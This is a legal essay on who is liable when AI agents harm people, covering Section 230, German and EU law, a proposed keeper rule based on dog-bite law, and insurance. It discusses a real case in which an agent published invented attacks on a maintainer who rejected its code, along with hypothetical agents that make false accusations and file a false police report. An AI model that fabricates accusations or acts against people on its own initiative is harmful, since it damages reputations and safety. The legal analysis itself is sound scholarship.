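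Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after two New York cases had given online services a reason not to moderate. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a federal court compared CompuServe to a bookshop. The company had not reviewed a newsletter it carried, so it was liable only if it knew or had reason to know of defamatory statements in it. In Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995), a state court held Prodigy fully responsible for its users' messages because it had used software and moderators to remove offensive ones. Congress replaced the CompuServe rule, which is close to scienter, with one that protects online services much more.

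### The wording and the test

The main provision of *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996), subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

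Courts usually divide the test for immunity into three conditions, and a defendant must meet all of them. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, which includes websites, apps and companies that sell internet access. The plaintiff must be seeking to treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information. And somebody else must have provided that information.

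Claimants cannot avoid the immunity merely by calling their claim something other than defamation. The law professor Eric Goldman discusses an example, Joan Doe v. Snap (2025), in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*. A man befriended a girl through Snapchat and later sexually assaulted her. She sued Snap, Verizon (which supplied parental-control software) and Apple (whose app store distributed the apps) on claims including negligence and defective products. A Delaware judge held all three immune because every claim was based on a failure to block another person's messages.

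A claim can succeed if it concerns the defendant's own conduct. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), three young men died in a car crash after reaching 123 miles an hour. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The Ninth Circuit let two of the families sue over the filter's design, because their claim did not depend on what any message said.

The leading case on who provided the information is Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008). The website made people looking for a flatmate state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to filter matches. The Ninth Circuit held that a service loses its immunity if it contributes materially to whatever makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by requiring those answers, but it remained immune for a box in which users could write whatever they liked. (The same court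 decided in 2012 that the questions had not broken housing law after all.)

A platform also keeps its immunity after someone complains. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats, at one point about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, but more of the fake advertisements appeared. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a federal appeal court held AOL immune even for posts it knew about, reasoning that a service facing liability after notice would delete anything that anyone complained about. This is the opposite of scienter, under which a warning makes the keeper liable.

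### Hosts and people who repost

GitHub would almost certainly be immune from a claim by Shambaugh. It runs a website, the claim would treat it as the publisher of the attack, and the attack came from somebody else's account.

A claimant probably could not defeat GitHub's immunity by arguing that an information content provider has to be a person or entity, and that nobody "provided" the post because no person wrote it. The operator created the account and told the agent to blog, and the developer's model composed the words, so the operator, the developer or both were partly responsible for the post. GitHub would not need to show which. But a host that itself ran the agent would be partly responsible for the words, and could lose its immunity.

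Hosts' protection has recently become a little weaker in the western states. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* that the statute's real benefit is getting bad claims dismissed as early as possible. Judges can still dismiss these claims early, but a host that loses at that stage will normally have to defend the rest of the case before it can appeal, and some hosts would delete a post rather than pay to do that.

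Section 230 protects users as well as companies, so it covers people who repost an attack. In Barrett v. Rosenthal (2006), a campaigner for alternative medicine had posted another person's article attacking two doctors on internet discussion groups. California's highest court held her immune, although one of the doctors had warned her that the article was false. In Chabot v. Frazier (2025), a case about republished news articles, a Texas appeals court used narrower language. It described the immunity as protecting someone who "merely passively permits" publication or republication, as Goldman reports in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*.

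On the Californian view, someone who reposted MJ Rathbun's attack would be immune from suit over its contents but not over any accusation they added. The same would be true if their agent reposted it automatically. If that agent rewrote the attack and invented a new detail, its operator would be in much the same position as MJ Rathbun's operator.

### The author of the agent software

Section 230's definition of an interactive computer service includes an "access software provider", which makes tools that can, for example, "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". But the provider must also give multiple users access to a server, and OpenClaw runs on each user's own machine. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, could argue that OpenClaw connects users to GitHub and other sites. The Ninth Circuit read the server requirement broadly in Zango v. Kaspersky (2009), where it protected the maker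 of an antivirus program that ran on users' computers and fetched updates from a server.

Steinberger may not need the immunity, because he neither wrote nor posted the attack. A claimant would have a stronger claim against the software's design, for example that it let an agent publish without approval. That claim would resemble the one in *Lemmon*, except that the speed filter was dangerous whatever anyone wrote, while an approval step would have helped Shambaugh only by stopping the attack from being published. A court that followed the Delaware decision would therefore probably treat Shambaugh's claim as one about publishing and hold Steinberger immune.

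### Whether AI-generated text is the developer's own

For the developer, the main dispute is whether the model's output is information that somebody else provided. Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer think that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, according to the Hoover Institution's introduction to their discussion of Starbuck's case. In his 2023 article on libel by AI, Volokh argued that a company whose program makes up an accusation is at least partly responsible for creating it, and that making it up materially contributes to what makes it defamatory. He thought this was true even though the model learned its words from other people's writing, because human libellers also use words that others have used.

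Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two main drafters of Section 230, agree that it does not cover generative AI. Their view carries some weight, but they gave it decades after the law passed, and courts interpret the text Congress enacted.

The best argument for developers relies on the list of things that access software may do, which includes digesting, reorganising and translating content. It would be strange for Congress to protect software that digests content if digesting turned its provider into an author. *Beyond the Search Bar* (Gray and Block, 2024) describes chatbots as "quasi search engines" because they draw on vast amounts of data to answer users' questions. Courts have long protected search engines, even when their software creates a misleading impression. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a Google search result showed the end of one court case, about indecency with a child, directly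 before the name of a man involved in the next. The man sued, and a federal appeal court held Google immune because it had only edited other people's text automatically.

This argument is reasonable for a summary that accurately repeats someone else's mistake, but weak for a hallucination, because nobody else provided the false statement. The definition of access software shows that the statute can protect a developer, but not that someone else provided the information. The developer might therefore have a defence if MJ Rathbun had copied a false claim about Shambaugh from a forum, but probably not for the details that Shambaugh says the agent invented.

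No American court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers a defamatory statement that a language model made up. The nearest rulings are about advertisements. In Bouck v. Meta, victims of a share fraud sued over advertisements they had seen on Facebook and Instagram, alleging that Meta's generative AI had developed the final content. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes one of the advertisements, which appeared to show the businessman Kevin O'Leary promoting a private group for stock tips. On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the allegations, if the evidence supported them, would be enough to "disrobe Meta of Section 230 immunity" (quoted by the law firm Finnegan).

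On the same day, he upheld Meta's immunity in a parallel case, Suddeth, because the claimants had based their case on how Meta chose who saw the advertisements. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* reports his view that the targeting tools were "content neutral on their own". Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, explains that the court later dismissed the Bouck victims' case because federal securities law preempted it.

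In its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the law firm Katten calls the Bouck ruling unprecedented. It is only one trial judge's decision, made before anyone had produced evidence. But Meta's AI had allegedly improved advertisements that fraudsters submitted. A model that writes a whole blog post contributes much more, so if Meta's immunity was in doubt, the immunity of that model's developer should be too.

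Google has not tested Section 230 immunity in Starbuck's case. Its motion to dismiss relied on damages, publication and actual malice, and Adams's opinion does not mention Section 230. Reports of Keene's case describe arguments about disclaimers and actual malice, not immunity. Google may have concluded that the defence would fail, as one of Starbuck's lawyers, Baughman, argues in *Defamation by chatbot*. It may also be keeping the defence for later, because a loss would set a precedent for every other claim over its AI's statements.

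### Whether the operator can blame the developer

If the developer is responsible for the model's words, the operator can argue that those words came from "another" information content provider, so the argument that removes the developer's immunity may protect the operator. MJ Rathbun's operator used GitHub, and a defamation claim would treat them as the publisher of the attack. Their immunity would therefore depend on whether someone else had provided the attack.

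The operator could point out that they wrote only a personality file and some very short replies, none of which mentioned Shambaugh. At most they encouraged the agent to be combative, and encouragement may not be a material contribution. In Jones v. Dirty World (2014), the owner of a gossip website chose which anonymous submissions to publish and added his own comments. A teacher sued over submissions that made sexual allegations about her, and a jury awarded her $338,000. A federal appeal court reversed the award, holding that the owner had not materially contributed to what made the submissions defamatory.

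The argument against immunity for the operator is that the agent's words were the operator's own. A person who is responsible "in part" for content counts as an information content provider, so the operator can be one even if the developer is too. The operator set the agent's task and personality, gave it a blog and told it to write. Nobody sent the operator the post, unlike the gossip that readers sent to Dirty World. The agent cannot be the other provider that immunity requires if it is a tool and not a person, as the Ninth Circuit held about Perplexity's shopping assistant under a different statute. OpenAI's terms, for example, give customers ownership of what its models write for them, which makes it harder to describe that text as content from OpenAI.

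The argument against the operator seems stronger, because someone who commissions a text is more like its author than like a person passing on gossip. But a court might decide that the operator was responsible for the post's tone and the developer for the falsehoods that make it defamatory. An operator who told the agent what to accuse Shambaugh of would not have this defence.

Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, so if operators were immune under it, a state could not make them liable as keepers for what their agents published. Under *Zeran*, an operator could read a complaint, leave the post up and still be immune. Harassing emails would raise the same problem, at least where the claim treated the operator as the speaker. Only Congress could then make liability depend on what the operator knew.

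### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

German courts have had no statute like Section 230 to apply when deciding whose words an AI's output is. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on a complaint by two publishing companies about Google's AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered "yes" and linked the publishers to dubious practices such as tricking customers into paid subscriptions. One of its sources was a law firm's warning about a different business.

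Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and so, like an ordinary search engine, would be liable only after notice of an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the AI overview answered the question in its own words, with its own structure, and included claims that were on none of the linked pages. The court treated the statements as Google's own because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

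The court also reasoned that the protection for search engines should not extend to AI summaries, because people could not sensibly use the internet without search engines but can manage without summaries, since they still have the links. Google argued that users know they should check what an AI tells them. The court thought that a complete answer gives readers little reason to check it, and that the feature would be much less useful if they had to check its answers.

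Its most persuasive reason was that if Google were not responsible for the accusation, nobody would be. Victims could not sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the accusation. The same is true of an accusation that an agent invents.

The court accepted that Google could rely on freedom of expression, but gave that freedom little weight because the summary came from an algorithm and did not express anybody's convictions. Security Management overstates the ruling when it reports that the court denied AI statements any free speech protection.

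The ruling is narrower than some coverage suggests. The court awarded no damages. It issued an interim injunction, which does not require fault under German law. The publishers had complained on 2 February, and Google told them to use an online form and three weeks later asked for more information. The court suggested that a provider might have to check a statement only after a complaint, but it did not need to decide this because Google had received a complaint and had not checked. The judgment therefore leaves some room for a rule like scienter, at least on when the duty to check begins.

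Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The company told The Decoder that the overviews should "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). An American developer would make much the same argument under Section 230.

In *AI and Liability*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier warns that the ruling, if it survives, could be devastating for the feature. He calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on an error rate of 10% and five trillion searches a year. That figure assumes that every search produces a summary, and most mistakes defame nobody, but there would be many claims if even a tiny proportion did.

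Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees German courts converging on the Munich view and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamburg case is the closest to one about an agent's post, because the chatbot Grok had published a false claim about a campaign group from its own account on X. But according to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the court in LG Berlin II (2026), a case about AI-generated content on imitation perfumes, took a different approach from Munich's. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the question.

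Under the Munich court's reasoning, MJ Rathbun's operator would probably be responsible for the attack because they set up the agent and gave it a blog. The operator could reply that, unlike Google, they had no influence over the model's algorithms. But they controlled the agent's instructions and could have stopped it.

### The European exemption for hosts

A company that only stores an agent's post has less protection in the European Union than in the United States. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, an EU regulation of 2022, exempts a host from liability for its users' content as long as the host does not actually know the content is illegal. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that learns of illegal content keeps the exemption only if it acts quickly to remove or block the content.

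This rule is much closer to scienter than Section 230 is. The two kinds of knowledge correspond roughly to actual knowledge and "reason to know". Under Article 16, a complaint gives the host actual knowledge if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content was illegal. A complaint that an agent has invented a criminal conviction might meet that test if it came with proof of a clean record. A complaint about an insult often would not, because even a lawyer might struggle to tell whether the insult was illegal.

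The exemption is still more lenient than the keeper rule. A host can be liable only if it knows about the particular post, so removing one attack by an agent does not make it liable for the next. A host that acts quickly is also protected, whereas the keeper of a dog known to bite is liable however careful they were. Article 23 is closer to a rule about propensity, because it requires online platforms, except small ones, to warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A platform could not keep serving an agent's account indefinitely just because it deleted each illegal post on request.

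A host that loses the exemption is liable only if the victim also has a claim under national law. Google could not use the exemption in Munich because, in the court's view, it had made the statements itself instead of merely storing them.

### Proposals to change Section 230

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed ending platform immunity for claims involving generative AI, but the bill did not pass. It would have clarified developers' legal position more than operators', because it applied to providers of interactive computer services that use or supply generative AI. MJ Rathbun's operator was only a user of such services.

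Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act goes much further and would repeal Section 230 completely two years after becoming law, according to Barnes & Thornburg. GitHub would then lose its immunity, along with the developer and the operator. Hosts could still rely on the First Amendment. In *Section 230*, a report for Congress, Brannon and Holmes (2024) expect it to protect some decisions about hosting other people's speech, but probably less fully than the statute does. Courts might also return to something like the CompuServe rule, under which a host's liability depended on what it knew.

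An undated proposal from the Office of Senator Warner would amend the statute instead, and would require defendants to prove that the immunity applied. A provider or user would lose protection to the extent that they had accepted payment to make the speech available, created it, or "funded the creation of the speech". An operator who blamed the developer for a model's output would probably still lose protection, because paying for the output funds its creation. But a host that charges its customers might lose protection too, even if it has nothing to do with what they write.

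### A victim who can find only the host

Suppose an AI agent publishes a blog post that falsely accuses a bookkeeper of stealing from clients, and nobody can trace the agent's operator. In the United States, she can ask the host to remove the post, and it may agree if the post breaks the host's rules, but she usually cannot force it to. She might be able to obtain the host's records by suing the unnamed operator, but the post may stay up even if she wins. In Hassell v. Bird (2018), a San Francisco lawyer won a judgment against a former client over Yelp reviews, and the trial court ordered Yelp to remove them. California's highest court held that Section 230 protected Yelp from that order.

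Congress has made an exception for intimate images. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, platforms must remove them, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The bookkeeper cannot use the Act to have a false accusation in words removed.

In the European Union, a victim's complaint could make the host choose between removing the post and risking liability. In English law, section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a website a defence if it did not post the statement itself, but it can lose that defence if the victim cannot identify the author and the website mishandles her complaint. The website normally has 48 hours to contact the author, who then has five days to reply. If the author does not reply, the website must remove the post to keep its defence. An AI agent could reply for its operator, but a reply asking to keep the post up must include the author's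 full name and postal address. The website can withhold those details from the victim unless a court orders their release.

The bookkeeper therefore has a good chance of getting the post removed in England or the European Union without finding the operator. But a host that follows the rules does not have to compensate her for the clients she has already lost. She would have to trace the operator or sue the developer to recover that loss.

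## The rules applied to four cases, and the evidence from dog-bite laws

A victim who finds an agent's operator still has to choose which rule to sue under. The rules cover different kinds of harm and depend on different facts, so a victim can have a good claim under one and none under another. Of the four cases below, all but the attack on Shambaugh are hypothetical.

### Four cases

Shambaugh's claim over MJ Rathbun's post is weak under every rule. Neither the keeper rule nor product liability covers damage to his reputation, and nobody had warned the operator. A negligence claim would need a new duty of care towards maintainers. Defamation is his best option, but most of the post was opinion or substantially true. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the opening lines, in which the agent denied that its code was bad. Even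 if the agent overrated its code, that does not defame Shambaugh for rejecting it. He would still have to identify the details he says the agent invented and show that they harmed him.

Suppose Shambaugh had emailed the operator on 13 February with a list of those details and proof that they were false. The operator tells the agent to be more professional and leaves it running. Two days later the agent falsely writes that a maintainer of an astronomy library, who has also rejected its code, takes secret payments from a company to keep out work by the company's rivals. She loses a consulting contract.

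The operator now knows of the agent's dangerous propensity, but the keeper rule still gives the woman it accused no claim, because she has suffered no physical injury or property damage. She does have a good claim in defamation. The accusation that she took bribes is a statement of fact, she can point to a lost contract, and a jury could easily find that the operator was negligent to let the agent keep publishing unread posts after the warning. She would probably not get punitive damages, since the operator had no particular reason to doubt this accusation before it appeared. The operator might argue that the developer provided the words, and claim immunity under Section 230.

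A false report to the police produces a different result. Suppose a shopkeeper's agent fills in an online form about a burglary. The form asks for a suspect, and the agent enters a former customer's name and address. Officers read the report, unlike the tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went to spam. They arrest the man and break his wrist. This time the injury is physical, so the keeper rule could apply, but the shopkeeper had no warning, and inventing details is normal for agents.

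His other claims are uncertain. Many American courts refuse to hold people liable in negligence for giving the police the wrong name, because they want witnesses to come forward. For the same reason, most states protect reports to the police from defamation claims unless the person making the report knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. In England, the Court of Appeal held in Westcott v Westcott (2008) that someone who complains to the police is immune from a defamation claim even if they acted maliciously. These protections are meant for people who report honest suspicions. The shopkeeper suspected nobody and never saw the report, so a court might refuse to apply them, but that would be new law. The man's claim against the developer may be stronger, if he can show that a reasonable design would have asked the shopkeeper before accusing anyone.

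In the last case, a customer leaves an online shop a bad review, and the shop's support agent posts a public reply saying that she has a history of refund fraud. In fact, she has made only one return, a pair of boots. She has the strongest claim of the four victims because the accusation is specific and damaging, the agent posted it on the shop's behalf, and the shop's records would have shown that it was false. If the court treats her refund history as a private matter, she may recover presumed damages under *Dun & Bradstreet* without proving actual malice.

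| Case | Keeper rule | Negligence | Product liability | Defamation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun's post | Nobody. The operator had no warning and the harm was not physical. | Probably nobody, unless a court recognises a new duty of care. | Nobody. The law does not cover reputation. | The operator, if Shambaugh proves a damaging falsehood and negligence. |
| Second attack after a warning (hypothetical) | Nobody. The operator knew of the propensity, but the harm was not physical. | Probably nobody, for lack of a duty. | Nobody. The law does not cover reputation. | The operator, if the maintainer proves falsity, negligence and her loss. |
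| False name given to the police (hypothetical) | Nobody, because the shopkeeper had no warning. | The shopkeeper, if the court accepts a duty and the man proves carelessness. | The developer, if the man proves that a feasible safer design would have prevented the arrest. | Probably nobody, unless the shopkeeper knew the report was false or was reckless. |
| Public accusation of refund fraud (hypothetical) | Nobody. The harm was not physical. | Probably nobody. Courts would treat the claim as defamation. | Nobody. The law does not cover reputation. | The shop, if the customer proves falsity and negligence. |

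### An adapted keeper rule

The keeper rule in its traditional form does not make anybody liable in these cases. A version written for agents could read as follows:

> An operator must take reasonable care that an agent does not injure other people, damage their property or reputation, or cause them severe distress. Once the operator has notice that the agent does such harm, the operator is liable for harm from any later similar act, however careful they were. Notice means receiving a complaint about the agent, or a developer's warning about its model, that describes a specific act and gives a reasonable person grounds to believe it. A message sent to any inbox or account the agent uses counts as received. If the harm comes from a false statement, the operator is liable after notice only if nobody checked the statement properly before publication.

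The last sentence is there because *Gertz* bars states from imposing liability for defamation without fault. An operator who knows that an agent invents accusations and still lets it publish them unchecked is at fault in the ordinary sense. The claimant would have to prove that nobody checked the statement. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court put the burden of proving both falsity and fault on a private claimant suing a newspaper over a matter of public concern. Public figures would still have to prove actual malice, and true statements and opinions would remain protected.

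Shambaugh would probably still lose over the first post because most of it would still be opinion, though he would no longer need to argue for a new duty of care. The astronomy maintainer would probably win under either rule, but under this one she could rely on Shambaugh's email and the lack of any check, and would not have to persuade a jury about what a careful operator does.

The man with the broken wrist would gain little from the adapted rule unless the legislature also removed the protection for police reports that no human read or believed. He could then recover from the shopkeeper without proving carelessness if someone had already complained about an earlier false report by the same agent. The shop's customer already has a good claim against the shop, but she might also have one against the agent's vendor if it had received similar complaints from other shops.

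The adapted rule makes the most difference in the harassment case. The maintainer who received forty hostile emails might recover nothing under existing American law. Under the adapted rule, the hobbyist would be liable for the thirty emails sent after she complained, if her distress was severe. But a state could apply the rule to published words only if Section 230 did not make the operator immune.

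### Objections to the adapted rule

A rule that depends on knowledge gives operators a reason to avoid learning what their agents do. The adapted rule weakens this incentive, because an operator cannot avoid notice by leaving the agent to answer its own mail, and one who never reads the logs may be negligent even before anyone complains. But if an agent harms people who never find out who did it, no one complains, and an operator who did not look is still better off than one who did. Only a rule that ignores what the operator knew, like the German rule for pets, would remove the incentive.

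The objection about free first bites is more serious, because a single model can run in millions of copies. Suppose 100,000 people each run an agent on the same model, each agent performs 1,000 tasks a year, and one task in 10,000 ends in an attack on somebody. The agents will make about 10,000 attacks in the year. If these occur at random, about 9,500 will be the first by that operator's agent, and about 500 will be repeat attacks by the same operator's agent. If notice came only from complaints about an operator's own agent, the stricter part of the rule would apply to only about one attack in twenty.

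That is why the rule also counts a developer's warning about the model, which would give notice to all 100,000 at once. Developers might warn about everything to shift liability to their customers, though requiring each warning to name a specific act would exclude the vaguest warnings. Product liability is still better suited to rare faults that every copy of a model shares, but it would have to cover damage to reputation and distress to help most of these victims.

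Free-speech advocates could object that fear of liability will make operators silence agents that mostly publish true and useful things. Before a complaint, the rule gives operators no reason to do this beyond the care that negligence law already requires. After a complaint, operators can let the agent keep publishing if someone checks what it writes about people, but checking may cost more than a post is worth to them.

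After one justified complaint about an invented quotation, a volunteer whose agent summarises council meetings would have to check every later summary for as long as the agent ran. A local newspaper that made one mistake would not face a rule like that. The rule could be less harsh if notice expired. California, for example, removes a dog from its list of potentially dangerous dogs after 36 months without another incident. A much shorter period would make sense for an agent that publishes every day.

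People could also invent complaints to put an operator on notice. A maintainer who dislikes coding agents might accuse them all of harassment, and could use an agent to write the complaints. But a false complaint alone does not make the operator liable. The agent must also do something similar later, and the complaint must give a reasonable person grounds to believe it. An operator can usually check a complaint against the agent's log in a few minutes.

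The risk is greater for an operator who receives thousands of complaints, a few of them true. American copyright law has a comparable problem with false demands to remove material from websites. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes people liable for demands they know to be false, but claims under that provision rarely succeed because knowledge is hard to prove. A similar penalty would probably deter few false complaints about agents. Requiring each complaint to include a link to the post or a copy of the message would do more.

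### What studies of dog laws have found

These arguments assume that operators respond to liability. Dog-bite laws ought to provide some evidence, since they differ between American states. *Table of Dog Bite Strict Liability Statutes* (Wisch and Conley, 2025) lists about 36 states with strict-liability statutes. In the others, victims generally have to prove scienter or negligence. But a limited search of the web and PubMed, a database of medical research, found no study that compared bites or insurance claims under strict liability and scienter. A good study would be difficult, because many of the statutes are decades old and the states differ in many other ways.

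Researchers have paid more attention to breed-specific laws, which ban or restrict dogs such as pit bulls whatever the individual dog has done. These laws resemble the wild-animal rule more than scienter. They are the closest model for a statute that classified certain AI models as dangerous.

Wyker and Gupta (2024), in *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities*, compared 48 zip codes that had a breed law with 94 that did not. Between 2010 and 2015, the areas with a law averaged 104 emergency visits for dog bites per 100,000 residents each year, compared with 99 in the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and matching the areas on population, housing and dog ownership did not change the conclusion. The study cannot rule out that towns with worse problems were more likely to pass a law. Both researchers work for the American Society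 for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which opposes breed laws.

In June 2010 Denmark banned the breeding, import and new ownership of 13 dog breeds. Owners had to have existing dogs of two of those breeds put down, and to muzzle and leash the rest in public. *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018) compares bites before and after the ban, using 2,622 bites treated between 2002 and 2015 at the hospital in Odense, Denmark's third-largest city. The average fell by 15% after the ban, from about 103 bites every six months to 87. But nearly all of the fall was in private places, where the muzzle and leash rules did not apply.

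Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the fall was no longer significant. They estimated a change of −7.5% in private places (uncertainty interval −49% to +56%) and +22% in public places (−36% to +105%). These ranges are so wide that the ban could have cut bites by a third or done nothing. The study is better evidence that simple before-and-after comparisons mislead than that the ban failed.

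Trembath, in *Evaluating the prevalence and effectiveness of breed-specific legislation*, identified 945 American municipal ordinances with breed-specific wording, of which 513 banned at least one breed. Only five studies of whether such laws work met the review's criteria, and three of them reported some effect while two reported none. Trembath graded the evidence as very low in quality, though it suggested that breed laws may reduce the number of bites serious enough to need a hospital stay.

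The evidence from Britain since it banned the XL Bully, a large bull breed, is no clearer. Countryfile's *Two years on* gives 32,568 recorded offences for 2024, 4% more than in 2023. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the ban, and the recorded number also depends on how often people report offences.

Enforcing rules about owners' behaviour may work better than breed laws. Clarke and Fraser (2013), in *Animal control measures and their relationship to the reported incidence*, collected bite rates from 22 Canadian municipalities and found no difference between those with and without breed laws. Places that issued more tickets to owners generally reported more bites, perhaps because active officials encourage people to report them. But the places that issued the most tickets reported far fewer bites than expected from that trend. Clarke and Fraser think very active enforcement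 probably reduced actual bites. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was small and the study was not an experiment.

The findings on breeds may not carry over to AI models. Breed bans have little effect on total bites partly because popular breeds, which legislators don't ban, do most of the biting. Wyker and Gupta estimate that a town would have to ban 6,667 dogs of a targeted breed to prevent one emergency visit a year, even if that breed accounted for 15% of bites. But a few popular models run a large share of agents, and a developer can change all the copies it serves at once. Restricting one faulty model could therefore prevent much more harm than restricting one breed. The Canadian result is weak evidence that whatever rule a legislature chose for operators would need regular enforcement.

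### What dog bites cost insurers

American insurers paid $1.86 billion for 28,450 dog-related injury claims in 2025, according to *Dog-Related Injury Claims on the Rise in 2025* (Nibbelin, 2026). The number of claims rose more than 25% from 2024, while the average cost per claim fell 5.5% to $65,450. *Dog Bite Claims Soar in Frequency and Cost* (Insurance Journal, 2025) gives 22,658 claims for 2024, nearly 19% more than in 2023.

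These figures don't show how well strict liability works. California, Florida and Texas had the most claims in 2024 because they have the most people. The first two have strict-liability statutes and Texas does not. A rise in claims may also mean that more victims are claiming, not that dogs are biting more.

Few dog bites lead to a claim. Wyker and Gupta cite a national average of 107 emergency visits for dog bites per 100,000 residents a year between 2015 and 2020. The 2025 total is only about eight claims per 100,000, or roughly one for every 13 visits. One reason is that between a fifth and a third of attacks are on members of the dog's own family, according to earlier research cited by Nilson and colleagues. Victims of AI agents may claim even less often, since many would not know whom to sue.

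Liability for dogs compensates victims largely because home insurance often pays. A standard American home policy covers the householder's liability for injuries and property damage, but covers libel only if the householder buys an extension. Under the adapted rule, a hobbyist whose agent defamed somebody would therefore often have no insurer to pay the claim.

### How insurers are treating AI agents

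Businesses are better insured against libel, but their insurers are starting to exclude AI. For years, general liability policies covered losses caused by AI because nothing in them excluded it, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes in December that this is ending, much as insurers stopped covering hacking by default about twenty years ago. Insurers are excluding AI because there have been few past claims and thousands could arrive at once.

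In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The one most relevant to harmful speech, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", the part of a business policy that normally pays for libel. It applies to any such injury "arising out of" a system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, from the industry newsletter insuranceintel, predicts that defamation claims will become harder to keep within general liability policies.

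If the shop in the last case had this exclusion in its policy, it would probably have to pay the customer itself. The words "arising out of" are broad enough to cause disputes even where a person was involved, for instance if an employee had read and approved the agent's reply. Another of the forms also excludes bodily injury and property damage, so the shopkeeper might not be covered for the broken wrist.

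In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, who helped write these forms, said he did not know how many insurers use them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought that some insurers would charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. The exclusion applies to almost any use of AI, including a failure to notice that somebody else's content came from AI. In Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026), John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

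Insurers that sell cover against hacking have mostly taken a milder approach. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they are generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. These policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can expose a company's data using access the company gave it, so there may be no intruder. Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, including one for failures of a single model that harm many companies at once. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell separate cover for AI faults such as hallucinations.

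These products are for businesses, so a legislature that wanted to make hobbyists insure their agents would first need companies willing to sell them a policy. Governments can also drop compulsory insurance, even for animals the law treats as dangerous. Since 1 July 2026, British owners who have permission to keep a banned breed no longer need liability insurance, according to the veterinary charity PDSA (2026).

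Insurance could also change what operators know. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk. Under a keeper rule, a company that bought this service would find it harder to deny knowing what its agents had done, and each blocked action could be evidence of a dangerous propensity. Some companies might therefore avoid monitoring. A court could discourage that by treating monitoring as evidence of reasonable care and its absence as evidence of negligence.
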